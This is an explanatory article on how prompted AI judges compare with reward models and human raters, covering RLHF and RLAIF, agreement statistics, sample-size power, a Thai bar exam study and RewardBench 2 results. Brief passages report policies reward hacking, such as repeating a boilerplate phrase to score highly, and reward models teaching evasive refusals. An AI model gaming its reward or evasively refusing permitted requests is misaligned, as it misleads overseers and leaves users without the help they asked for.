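# How well zero-shot AI judges approximate reward models and human preferences

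## Human raters, reward models and prompted judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model, mostly to save money and time. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling by a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

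The cheapest way to automate grading is to prompt a general instruction-tuned model, perhaps a small one, rather than use a specialized evaluator. Whether such a judge can replace human raters, or a reward model trained on their judgments, depends on how closely the three agree, and they evaluate answers in rather different ways.

### One prompt, two responses

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple example that can be used to compare human raters, reward models and prompted judges. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is a full sentence naming sharks, whales and dolphins as common ocean animals. B is more informative, but A gives the two animals the prompt asked for.

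A human rater reads two responses to a prompt and picks one. The dataset usually keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the rater's reasons or how close the call was. A single pick is noisy. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), three students compared 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on only 55% to 58% of the pairs. Random verdicts would have matched on 33%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, agreed with individual students about 60% of the time and with their majority vote 68.6% of the time. So a judge's agreement with people depends a good deal on whether it is compared with one person or with the majority vote of several.

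Developers train a reward model on many thousands of picks between two responses. The model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. To compare two responses, it scores each one separately, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the language model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into the score.

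A zero-shot judge has not been trained for the task and is given no worked examples in its prompt. It can make a pairwise judgement of which of two responses is better, or give a pointwise rating, which scores one response on its own. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces a widely used pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the responses, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. For pointwise ratings of summaries, Lee and colleagues asked for a number from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect) and derived the score from the probabilities the model gave to the ten numbers.

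On the ocean prompt, the untrained judge, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, mistakenly favored B for its more comprehensive list. After Mahan and colleagues trained the same model on preference labels, it chose A, giving the reason that the user had asked for two species and B named three. This example shows a kind of case on which a prompted judge and a trained evaluator can disagree, but not how often they do.

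### From picks to scores

The step from picks to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

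P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the picks in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the rater chose A, the loss on that pair is 0.31 when the model scores A one point above B, and 1.31 when it scores B one point above A. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the model's weights.

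Only the difference between the two scores appears in either formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, as Lambert points out. The added constant can also differ between prompts. Every training pair consists of two responses to one prompt, so adding 5 to all scores on cooking questions and subtracting 3 from all scores on legal ones would leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 2.1 for an answer about oceans and 0.4 for an answer about tax law therefore does not mean that the ocean answer is better. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so these constants won't be random, but the comparisons don't determine them.

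Such an offset does not change which response to a given prompt earns the highest reward during reinforcement learning, but it can make the learning signal noisy. Mahan and colleagues describe the reward-modelling objective as underconstrained for this reason, and note that earlier RLHF work subtracted the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the resulting difference equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the new response beats the reference.

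Unlike reward model scores, a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 should in principle be comparable across prompts, because the judge's instructions describe both ends of the scale. But a gap of 2 between ratings doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, whereas a gap of 2 between Bradley-Terry scores predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 88% of the time. For training, the relevant comparisons are between responses to the same prompt. Pooling ratings and rewards from many prompts and correlating them mixes real disagreement about responses with offsets in the rewards that carry no information.

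### Where the judge enters the training

All these pipelines start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good example answers. This SFT baseline is the starting point for the policy, the model that reinforcement learning goes on to change. In RLHF the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise, in the version that Lee and colleagues use, is the average over responses of

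(1 − β) × reward − β × KL(policy, SFT baseline).

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's output has drifted from the baseline's, and β (0.05 in these runs) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without such a penalty, a policy can learn to produce bad text that scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Canonical RLAIF changes only the source of the labels. A judge compares pairs of responses, a reward model trains on the judge's verdicts, and the policy trains against that reward model. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders, because language models can favor the first or second response regardless of content (position bias). They averaged the two results into a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and trained the reward model to reproduce it. They regard this as a form of distillation, which means training one model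 to imitate another. The reward model probably learns the judge's systematic errors too.

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), which the same paper introduced, uses no reward model. The judge rates each response during reinforcement learning, and the rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward. The argument for d-RLAIF is that a reward model goes stale because it is trained on the initial policy's responses, and the policy's responses become less like those as the policy changes. A judge that never trained on those responses does not have this particular problem.

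In canonical RLAIF, the judge finishes its work before reinforcement learning begins, so even a large judge that needs a lot of computation may be practical. In direct RLAIF, which has no reward model between the judge and the policy, the judge must score every response the policy produces. This pushes developers towards small judges. To save computation, Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three Google models they used as labellers. Direct RLAIF also relies on pointwise ratings, so evidence that a model is good at picking the better of two responses only partly applies to it.

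RLAIF began at the AI company Anthropic with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. For each pair of responses, a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The prompt included worked examples, so this was not yet a zero-shot judge. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

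According to Lambert, RLAIF has since become a default method in the field, though companies still treat human data as a valuable asset. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels tends to average out noise but doesn't remove bias, which a policy can learn to exploit during training.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

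An evaluation of a judge can test whether it agrees with people, whether it agrees with a reward model, or whether training on its feedback produces a policy that people prefer. These questions are easy to confuse, both in papers and in practice, and a good result on one is weaker evidence about the others than it seems.

Agreement with a reward model is the easiest to measure, because it requires only computing time and no raters. But it does not show whether the judge or the reward model is right when they disagree. Suppose a reward model matches the human choice on 75 of 100 pairs and a judge matches it on 70. They could agree with each other on as few as 45 pairs or as many as 95, depending on whether they make errors on different pairs or the same ones. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 60. With the two accuracies held fixed, higher agreement means more shared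 errors. In the independent case, the reward model would match the human choice on 22 or 23 of the 40 pairs where they disagree, and the judge on 17 or 18, so knowing which is more accurate overall gives little help in deciding which is right on a particular pair.

Overvaluing length is the most obvious mistake the evaluators might share. Cui and colleagues warn that language model annotators may favour longer responses, as well as certain positions and styles. Human raters can also favour length, and a reward model can learn this from them. In the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues, summaries averaged 161 characters from the policy trained on human feedback and 164 from the policy trained on AI feedback, against 132 from the SFT baseline. The longer summaries may have covered more of the text, so these figures don't establish a bias in either kind of feedback. But if both evaluators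 do overvalue length, they will agree about response B on the ocean prompt, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

A reward model can also be wrong, in which case a judge would be right to disagree with it. In work before *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses. A flat refusal is perfectly harmless, and the researchers think the resulting data probably taught their reward models to favour evasiveness. They later told raters to prefer, between equally harmless responses, the one that explained its objection. Under these instructions, the harmlessness ratings of the policy trained on the older human labels fell late in its training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive. A judge that marked down canned refusals would have agreed with the later raters but disagreed with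 both the reward model and the earlier raters, so how well a judge matches human preferences depends on what the raters were asked to look for.

A reward model's labels may come from another AI model rather than from people. For their UltraFeedback dataset, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score some 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and they trained one version of their reward model only on the averages of those scores. That version predicted human preferences fairly well. Across four datasets of human choices, it picked the response people preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for a version also trained on human data. Still, a judge that agrees with such a reward model is agreeing with a model trained on GPT-4's scores. The same caution applies to test sets. Mahan and colleagues' abstract refers to labels that match human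 preference judgements, but one of their main tests uses held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

Developers ultimately want to know whether people prefer the finished policy, and neither kind of agreement settles that. When Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summarisation on labels from two different judge prompts, the one that matched held-out human choices more often (77.9% against 74.2%) led to the worse policy. That is a single pair of policies, and the researchers still expect more accurate reward models to be more useful in general. But there may be exceptions, because an accuracy test counts every pair in a fixed set equally, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including responses unlike anything in the set. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long on AI feedback and the policy began to answer most hostile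 prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". An evaluator that overrates that phrase might lose almost no accuracy on a test set where it rarely appears, but a policy rewarded for the phrase will use it everywhere.

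## Measuring agreement on a small sample

Comparing a judge with people, or with a reward model, means comparing two sets of scores or verdicts on the same responses. These sets are often small because human labels cost money. A team that checks a judge by hand may have 20, 50 or perhaps 200 responses, and at those sizes chance can affect the result more than any real difference between judges. The result also depends on the statistic used, since each one responds to some kinds of disagreement and not to others.

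### Five ways to put a number on agreement

Suppose people rate five responses to one prompt at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and a judge rates the same five at 7, 6, 7, 8 and 8. The judge is lenient by 1.8 points on average and uses only a narrow part of the scale. It puts the two worst responses in the wrong order. It also ties the first response with the third, and the fourth with the fifth.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how close the five points lie to a straight line. For each response, we subtract each column's average from the score in that column and multiply the two differences. We then add up the products and divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared differences. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0.73 here. Adding a constant to every rating leaves r unchanged, so a judge that rated every response three points too high could still have an r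 of 1.

Real judges have such offsets. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small judges rate 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B correlated with the average human rating at 0.275 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.340. Llama's ratings were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high, but the correlations don't reflect this. A constant offset does little harm when a judge only ranks responses to one prompt, but it would do a lot of harm to a team that kept every answer rated above 60.

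Spearman correlation replaces the scores in each column with their ranks (tied scores share the average rank) and then computes Pearson correlation on the ranks. In the example, it is 0.79. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if people had rated the best response 7.5 instead of 9. This is useful when the steps on a rating scale mean little, but it discards information when the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

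Kendall's tau-b compares responses two at a time. Five responses make ten pairs. The judge puts seven in the same order as people, one in the opposite order, and ties two. If C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in the opposite order,

tau-b = (C − D) / √(pairs the judge does not tie × pairs the people do not tie),

which gives 6 / √(8 × 10), or 0.67. Like Spearman, tau-b depends only on order, but it handles ties explicitly. A tie costs the judge something, though less than a reversal.

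Pairwise accuracy is simpler still, and closest to what a reward model learns from. It is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the response that people preferred. Accuracy here is 7 out of 8, or 88%, if the two ties are left out, 80% if each tie counts as half a success, and 70% if ties count as failures. If a judge ties often, its accuracy means little unless the rule for counting ties is also given. Telling a 2 from a 9 also counts no more towards accuracy than telling a 4 from a 5. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 62% is the same result as a tau of 0.24.

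Part of that accuracy comes from luck, since a coin would get half the pairs right. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. If both sides choose response A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 70% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.40. If people pick the response shown first in 60% of pairs and a judge always picks the first, they agree 60% of the time, but chance agreement is also 60%, so kappa is 0. The agreement Cui and colleagues found between their student raters corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.33 to 0.37.

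Kappa also works on ratings, but plain kappa counts a 7 against an 8 as a complete mismatch. In the five-response example, no rating matches exactly, and plain kappa is −0.09. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each mismatch by the square of its size, is 0.27. Subtracting two points from each of the judge's ratings would raise weighted kappa to 0.41 by reducing the offset between the two sets of ratings. Pearson would stay at 0.73 because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation.

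For this reason *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medicine, advises reading correlation and agreement separately. It found 13 studies with correlations between judges and experts, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Ten of these are Pearson correlations and three are Spearman, so they are not all directly comparable. Weighted kappa can also be high when a judge has a systematic bias, as Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

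Agreement statistics can also diverge because nearly all the ratings are the same. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people who rated 209 recordings of customer-support conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. For clarity of speech, the model came within one point of the people's average on 90.9% of recordings, but Krippendorff's alpha among the three people was −0.15. Alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

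The average rating for speech clarity was 4.43, so there was little variation in the ratings. A judge that answered 4 every time would have come within a point of every average from 3 to 5, and would probably have scored about as well as Gemini. The researchers attribute the low alpha to ratings clustering near the top of the scale, and prefer the simple percentage. Clustering is only part of the explanation, since two raters' averages for speech clarity differed by more than a point (3.74 against 4.85), and alpha rightly counts that as disagreement.

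### Intervals and power

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and the usual way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation. Since r cannot exceed 1, chance pushes a high r further down than up. The transformed value

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

does not have this problem. It varies in a roughly normal way, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent responses. An observed r of 0.40 becomes a z of 0.424. With 20 responses the standard error is 0.243, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives −0.05 to 0.90. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.72. On this evidence the judge might be worthless or very good.

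| Independent responses | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.40 | Smallest r whose interval excludes zero | Chance of detecting a true r of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.05 to 0.72 | 0.44 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 85 | 0.20 to 0.56 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.28 to 0.51 | 0.14 | 99% |

The last column is the study's power, the chance that its interval will exclude zero if the true correlation is 0.30. To find the sample size needed for 80% power, one adds 1.96 (from the 95% interval) and 0.84 (from the 80% power), divides the sum by the z value of the correlation, squares the result and adds 3. This gives about 85 responses for a true r of 0.30 and 194 for 0.20, a figure that also appears in *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis*. *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU,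 a brain-research unit in Cambridge, quotes a quicker rule, 8/r², as enough for at least 80% power. That rule gives 89 responses for 0.30 and 200 for 0.20.

Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With 20 responses, a correlation must be at least 0.44 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. If the true correlation is 0.30, every study of this size that reports a significant positive result overstates it by about half or more. Published successes from small studies can therefore make judges look much better than they are.

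Comparing two judges takes far more data than showing that one beats chance. A study that tested the judges on different responses would need about 1,200 responses per judge to distinguish a true correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.30 with 80% power. Testing both on the same responses usually reduces that number, because both then score the same easy and hard cases. Even so, a ranking of judges based on 50 responses is unlikely to be reliable unless the gaps between them are very large.

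For pairwise accuracy the Wilson interval does the same job as Fisher's. If p is the observed share of agreements, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Agreement on 31 of 50 pairs is 62%, with a confidence interval from about 48% to 74%, so the result is consistent with chance. One more agreement would lift the lower limit to just above 50%, so at this sample size a single pair can determine whether the result counts as evidence that the judge beats chance. With 124 agreements out of 200, also 62%, the interval narrows to between 55% and 68%. Arawjo tested several interval methods in simulations of small AI evaluations and recommends Wilson's for yes-or-no data.

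When two evaluators judge the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on help show which is more accurate. In the earlier example of a reward model with 75% accuracy and a judge with 70%, the reward model was right on about 23 of the 40 disputed pairs. A fair coin would split 40 tosses at least that unevenly about 43% of the time, so this sample of 100 pairs gives almost no reason to prefer the reward model.

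Spearman correlation has a somewhat larger standard error than Pearson. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an improved formula for it, which on Fisher's scale is

√((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)).

This interval is only 4% wider than Fisher's at r = 0.40, where 50 responses give a range from 0.13 to 0.62, and 15% wider at r = 0.80. The approximation assumes that ties are rare. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute of veterinary epidemiology, warns that heavy ties make it less accurate. Judges that rate from 1 to 10 produce many ties.

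The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any statistic, including those with no simple formula for the standard error, and does not assume normally distributed ratings. One draws rows at random from the sample, putting each back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original, and then recomputes the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the interval. This interval can differ considerably from one calculated with a formula. For Qwen's correlation of 0.340 with people, Fisher's formula would give 0.24 to 0.44 if all 300 responses were independent, while Tiwari's bootstrap gave 0.18 to 0.49.

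However, the bootstrap can only reuse rows in the sample. If a set of 20 responses contains no example of the kind that a judge gets badly wrong, none of the resamples will either. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 support tickets under eight prompts, then drew thousands of samples of 20 tickets and bootstrapped the differences in accuracy between prompts. Intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so 88% of the time, and those from a supposedly better variant of the bootstrap did so only 82% of the time. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The tests behind that advice used averages and differences, not correlations, but the cause is the same. For a correlation on 30 responses, the cautious course is to compute both intervals and use the wider one.

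### Several responses to one prompt

These formulas assume independent rows, and responses to one prompt rarely are. If a judge misreads a question about tax, it will probably misrate every answer to it. The second, third and fourth answers then add less information than the first. A rough guide from survey sampling is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c),

where m is the number of responses per prompt and c is the correlation between errors on the same prompt. With four responses to each of 50 prompts and a c of 0.5, the 200 responses are worth about 80, and the interval around an r of 0.40 widens from between 0.28 and 0.51 to between 0.20 and 0.57.

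Pairs of responses to the same prompt also aren't independent. Four responses make six pairs, but a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C. Counting all six pairs as separate evidence makes the Wilson interval too narrow.

A bootstrap can account for correlation between responses to the same prompt if it resamples whole prompts, with all their responses. Tiwari's bootstrap instead resampled 300 answers individually, although they comprised three answers to each of 100 questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals suggest. Even when it resamples whole prompts, the bootstrap is still weak in small samples. A study with 20 responses to each of ten prompts has only ten units to resample, not 200.

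Differences between prompts can also distort the correlation. Suppose there are three prompts with two responses each. The judge scores them (3, 2), (6, 5) and (9, 8), and people score them (2, 3), (5, 6) and (8, 9). The correlation over all six responses is 0.92, even though the judge gets the order wrong on every prompt. A policy trained on the judge's scores would learn to produce the response people rate lower for each prompt.

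In each column, the squared distances from the average add up to 37.5, of which 36 comes from differences between prompts and 1.5 from differences within them. Judge and people agree completely on the first and disagree completely on the second, so the correlation is (36 − 1.5) / 37.5 = 0.92. Pooling all 15 possible pairs of responses also inflates pairwise accuracy, to 80%, although accuracy within prompts is zero.

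Pooling can also hide agreement. Suppose a reward model scored those six responses (8, 9), (5, 6) and (2, 3). It would order every pair correctly, yet its scores would correlate with people's at −0.92. Comparison data do not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt, so a low pooled correlation between a judge and a reward model may be a poor measure of how well they agree on which responses are better.

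The within-prompt correlation avoids both errors. It is the correlation between judge and human scores after subtracting each prompt's average judge score and average human score. Computing tau-b for each prompt and averaging the results serves much the same purpose. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a pooled correlation of 0.47 but a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 for the same judge.

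Subtracting each prompt's average leaves less independent information for estimating the correlation. For n responses to k prompts, the standard error on Fisher's scale becomes 1/√(n − k − 2), which is the ordinary formula when k is 1. With 50 responses to 25 prompts, an observed within-prompt correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.68. Treating the 50 responses as independent would give 0.14 to 0.61, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

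Extreme items can inflate agreement in a similar way. In the call-recording study, 57 of the 209 recordings were copies that researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by adding noise or cutting speech short. On audio clarity, the average correlation between two human raters was 0.47 over the full set. Without the damaged copies it fell to 0.07, and the correlation between Gemini and the raters fell from 0.25 to 0.04. Most of the apparent agreement came from the raters and Gemini noticing the damage. A test set that pairs good answers with deliberately bad ones will overstate a judge's agreement in the same way, and it will be a poor test of how the judge compares the answers of similar quality that a policy produces in training.

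### How rater noise limits correlation

Even a judge with excellent taste cannot correlate perfectly with noisy human ratings. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variation that would reappear if other raters of the same kind, or another run of the judge, scored the same responses. The rest is noise. Noise in one column is unrelated to noise in the other, so it adds nothing to their shared variation, but it does add to the total variation by which the correlation is divided. The highest correlation one can expect is therefore

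√(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human scores).

If two sets of scores have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the highest correlation we can expect to observe between them is 0.59. An observed correlation of 0.40 is about two thirds of that ceiling, so it indicates closer agreement than it would if the ceiling were 1.

Averaging ratings from several people raises the maximum correlation a judge can reach with them. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of nine has 0.9. A judge with a reliability of 0.7 can then correlate at most 0.72 with the average of three raters and 0.79 with the average of nine. Correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore not directly comparable.

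Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the "true" agreement can give very misleading results on a small sample. For an r of 0.40 on 50 responses, dividing the confidence interval by a ceiling of 0.59 gives a range from 0.23 to 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The reliabilities are also estimates with their own intervals, usually based on even fewer ratings.

Many studies instead compare the judge's correlation with people to the correlation between two people. This comparison is useful, but a judge can exceed the human correlation. If two single raters correlate at 0.5, a judge with no noise could reach 0.71 with each of them. Similarly, if two people each pick the better response 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 62.5% of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 75%. In the UltraFeedback study, GPT-4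 agreed with individual students slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, which may only mean that its judgments were less noisy than theirs.

A judge can also easily match the level of agreement between people when people hardly agree with each other, so a match in that case is very weak evidence that the judge is good. Sayyad and colleagues found that on five of their eight qualities, Gemini's correlation with people was within 0.07 of the correlation between people, and concluded that Gemini behaves like a fourth rater on those five. On speech clarity, Gemini's correlation with people was 0.08, and the correlation between people was 0.01.

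Noise explains almost none of the disagreement between the AI judges and the human raters in Tiwari's study. The nine raters correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. One judge gave the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so on 92.3%. The judges could therefore have correlated with people at close to 1, so their actual correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 reflect a real difference in judgement. The two judges correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people, which suggests that they share some errors. The raters' agreement is very high for open-ended answers, perhaps because the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and many were plainly bad. Ratings of good answers from a modern model would probably be much noisier.

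### Fifteen answers from the Thai bar exam

A study of law exams, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), shows how several of these problems can arise together. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Three leading language models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) marked the same answers. All six received the question, the official marking rules and a model answer.

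Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models. The bootstrap interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71, or from worse than chance to fairly good agreement. The interval for the models runs from 0.54 to 0.91 and overlaps it. The interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.76, so the models probably did agree more with one another on this material than the examiners did, but 15 answers are too few to determine how much more.

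The gap came almost entirely from three answers to one question. All three reached the right conclusion but did not name the legal provision it depended on, and the marking rules do not specify how serious that omission is. One examiner treated it as fatal and gave 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The examiners' low alpha of 0.36 therefore reflects one examiner's consistent view of one legal point rather than general unreliability.

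This also helps explain why the interval is wide. Each bootstrap sample draws 15 answers with replacement from the original 15, and about 3.5% of samples contain none of the three disputed answers. In those samples, alpha should be around 0.73, close to the interval's upper limit of 0.71. Other samples include the disputed answers five or six times, which pushes alpha towards zero or below.

Even an interval that wide may be too narrow. The 15 answers came from five examinees who each answered three questions, but the bootstrap treated them as 15 independent items. All three disputed answers were to the second question, so replacing that question would have removed them all. Resampling whole questions would account for this, but with only three questions the result would be nearly useless. Unknown to the examiners, one of the five examinees was Claude 4.6 Opus, which was also one of the three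 model judges and so marked some of its own answers.

The researchers then extended the test to 26 models. On the disputed answers, 22 of them gave average marks close to those of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. Agreement among AI judges therefore doesn't establish that they agree with people, especially where people hold more than one defensible view. A developer who chooses the judge closest to a human panel's average will tend to choose one that follows the majority, and the average alone won't show that there was a minority view.

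### What a small study should report

The most important numbers to report are how many prompts the study used, how many responses each prompt received, and how many people rated each response. Readers can use these to estimate the uncertainty even if the study gives no confidence interval. The study should also explain how it chose the prompts and whether any responses were deliberately bad. Arawjo's checklist for studies that mix human and AI ratings also includes reporting the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and not tuning the judge on the responses later used to test it. Adjusting the prompt after looking at a few disagreements counts as tuning.

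When a judge's scores will be used to train a policy, the main result should be a within-prompt statistic, with a confidence interval that treats prompts as the units. The study should also report the tie rate, the rule for handling ties, and the judge's average offset from human scores, which correlations don't measure. Agreement among the human raters needs a confidence interval too, because it is often the least certain number in the study. If the judge's scores will later replace human scores in a larger comparison, researchers can also use the human labels to correct the resulting estimate.

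For such corrections to work, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition a study compares, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Those numbers are low for measuring agreement. With 30 independent responses, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.66.

When the number of human ratings is fixed, more prompts usually help more than additional responses to the same prompts, and more responses tend to help more than additional raters. Suppose one rater has a reliability of 0.5 and a judge without noise would correlate at 0.60 with noise-free human scores. Rating 300 responses once each would give an expected correlation of 0.42, about 7.8 standard errors from zero. Rating 100 responses three times each would give a higher correlation, 0.52, but only 5.7 standard errors from zero. Still, a few dozen responses should have two or more raters, because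 otherwise the team can't tell whether a low correlation comes from the judge or from the human raters.

A good report of a small test can be as short as this: "The judge chose the response that one rater preferred on 31 of 50 prompts with two responses each (62%, 95% interval 48% to 74%). It had to choose one response, and we showed the pairs in random order. A second rater judged 20 of these prompts and agreed with the first on 14 (70%, interval 48% to 85%)." These intervals are so wide that the judge might be no better than chance, or might agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, so the next step is to collect more prompts.

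## Prompted judges and trained reward models on the same preference pairs

Several groups have tested prompted judges and trained reward models on the same preference pairs. These tests usually include thousands of pairs, so chance affects the results much less than it does with 50 responses. The main difficulty in interpreting the results is that the labels measure different things. In some tests the right choice is the response a person voted for, while in others it is the factually correct response or the one GPT-4 scored higher. Judges and reward models have different strengths, so which is more accurate depends partly on the labels.

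Most of the detailed experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. They are still useful because some compared prompted and trained versions of the same model, which newer rankings rarely do.

### The picture since 2025

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the evaluator succeeds only if it ranks the right one first. Guessing would succeed on 25% of prompts. An evaluator that preferred the right response to each wrong one 75% of the time, independently, would succeed on only 42%, so these scores are not comparable with pairwise accuracies. The sixth area, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether an evaluator ranks all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly favouring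 one right answer over another.

The labels mostly record whether a response is correct. Software checks whether a response follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. For factual accuracy, two language models must give the same verdict. The researchers checked the mathematics and safety examples by hand. A high score therefore shows that an evaluator can find the correct response, which is related to agreeing with people but isn't the same.

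| Evaluator | Type | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
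| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 72.8 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters came first, ahead of general models that were among the strongest available at the time. Another reward model and two specialised judges from Contextual AI ranked between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the better of the two judges scored 82.1%. The average gives each area equal weight, although one has 495 prompts and another has 102. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of about 2 points either side of each average. The top reward model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real, but gaps of a point or two between other entries could easily be due to chance.

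Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top reward model in one area, mathematics, by 12 points, probably because a general model can work through a problem before giving a verdict, while a reward model must score it in one pass. Gemini lost by 18 points on staying on topic, where the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.

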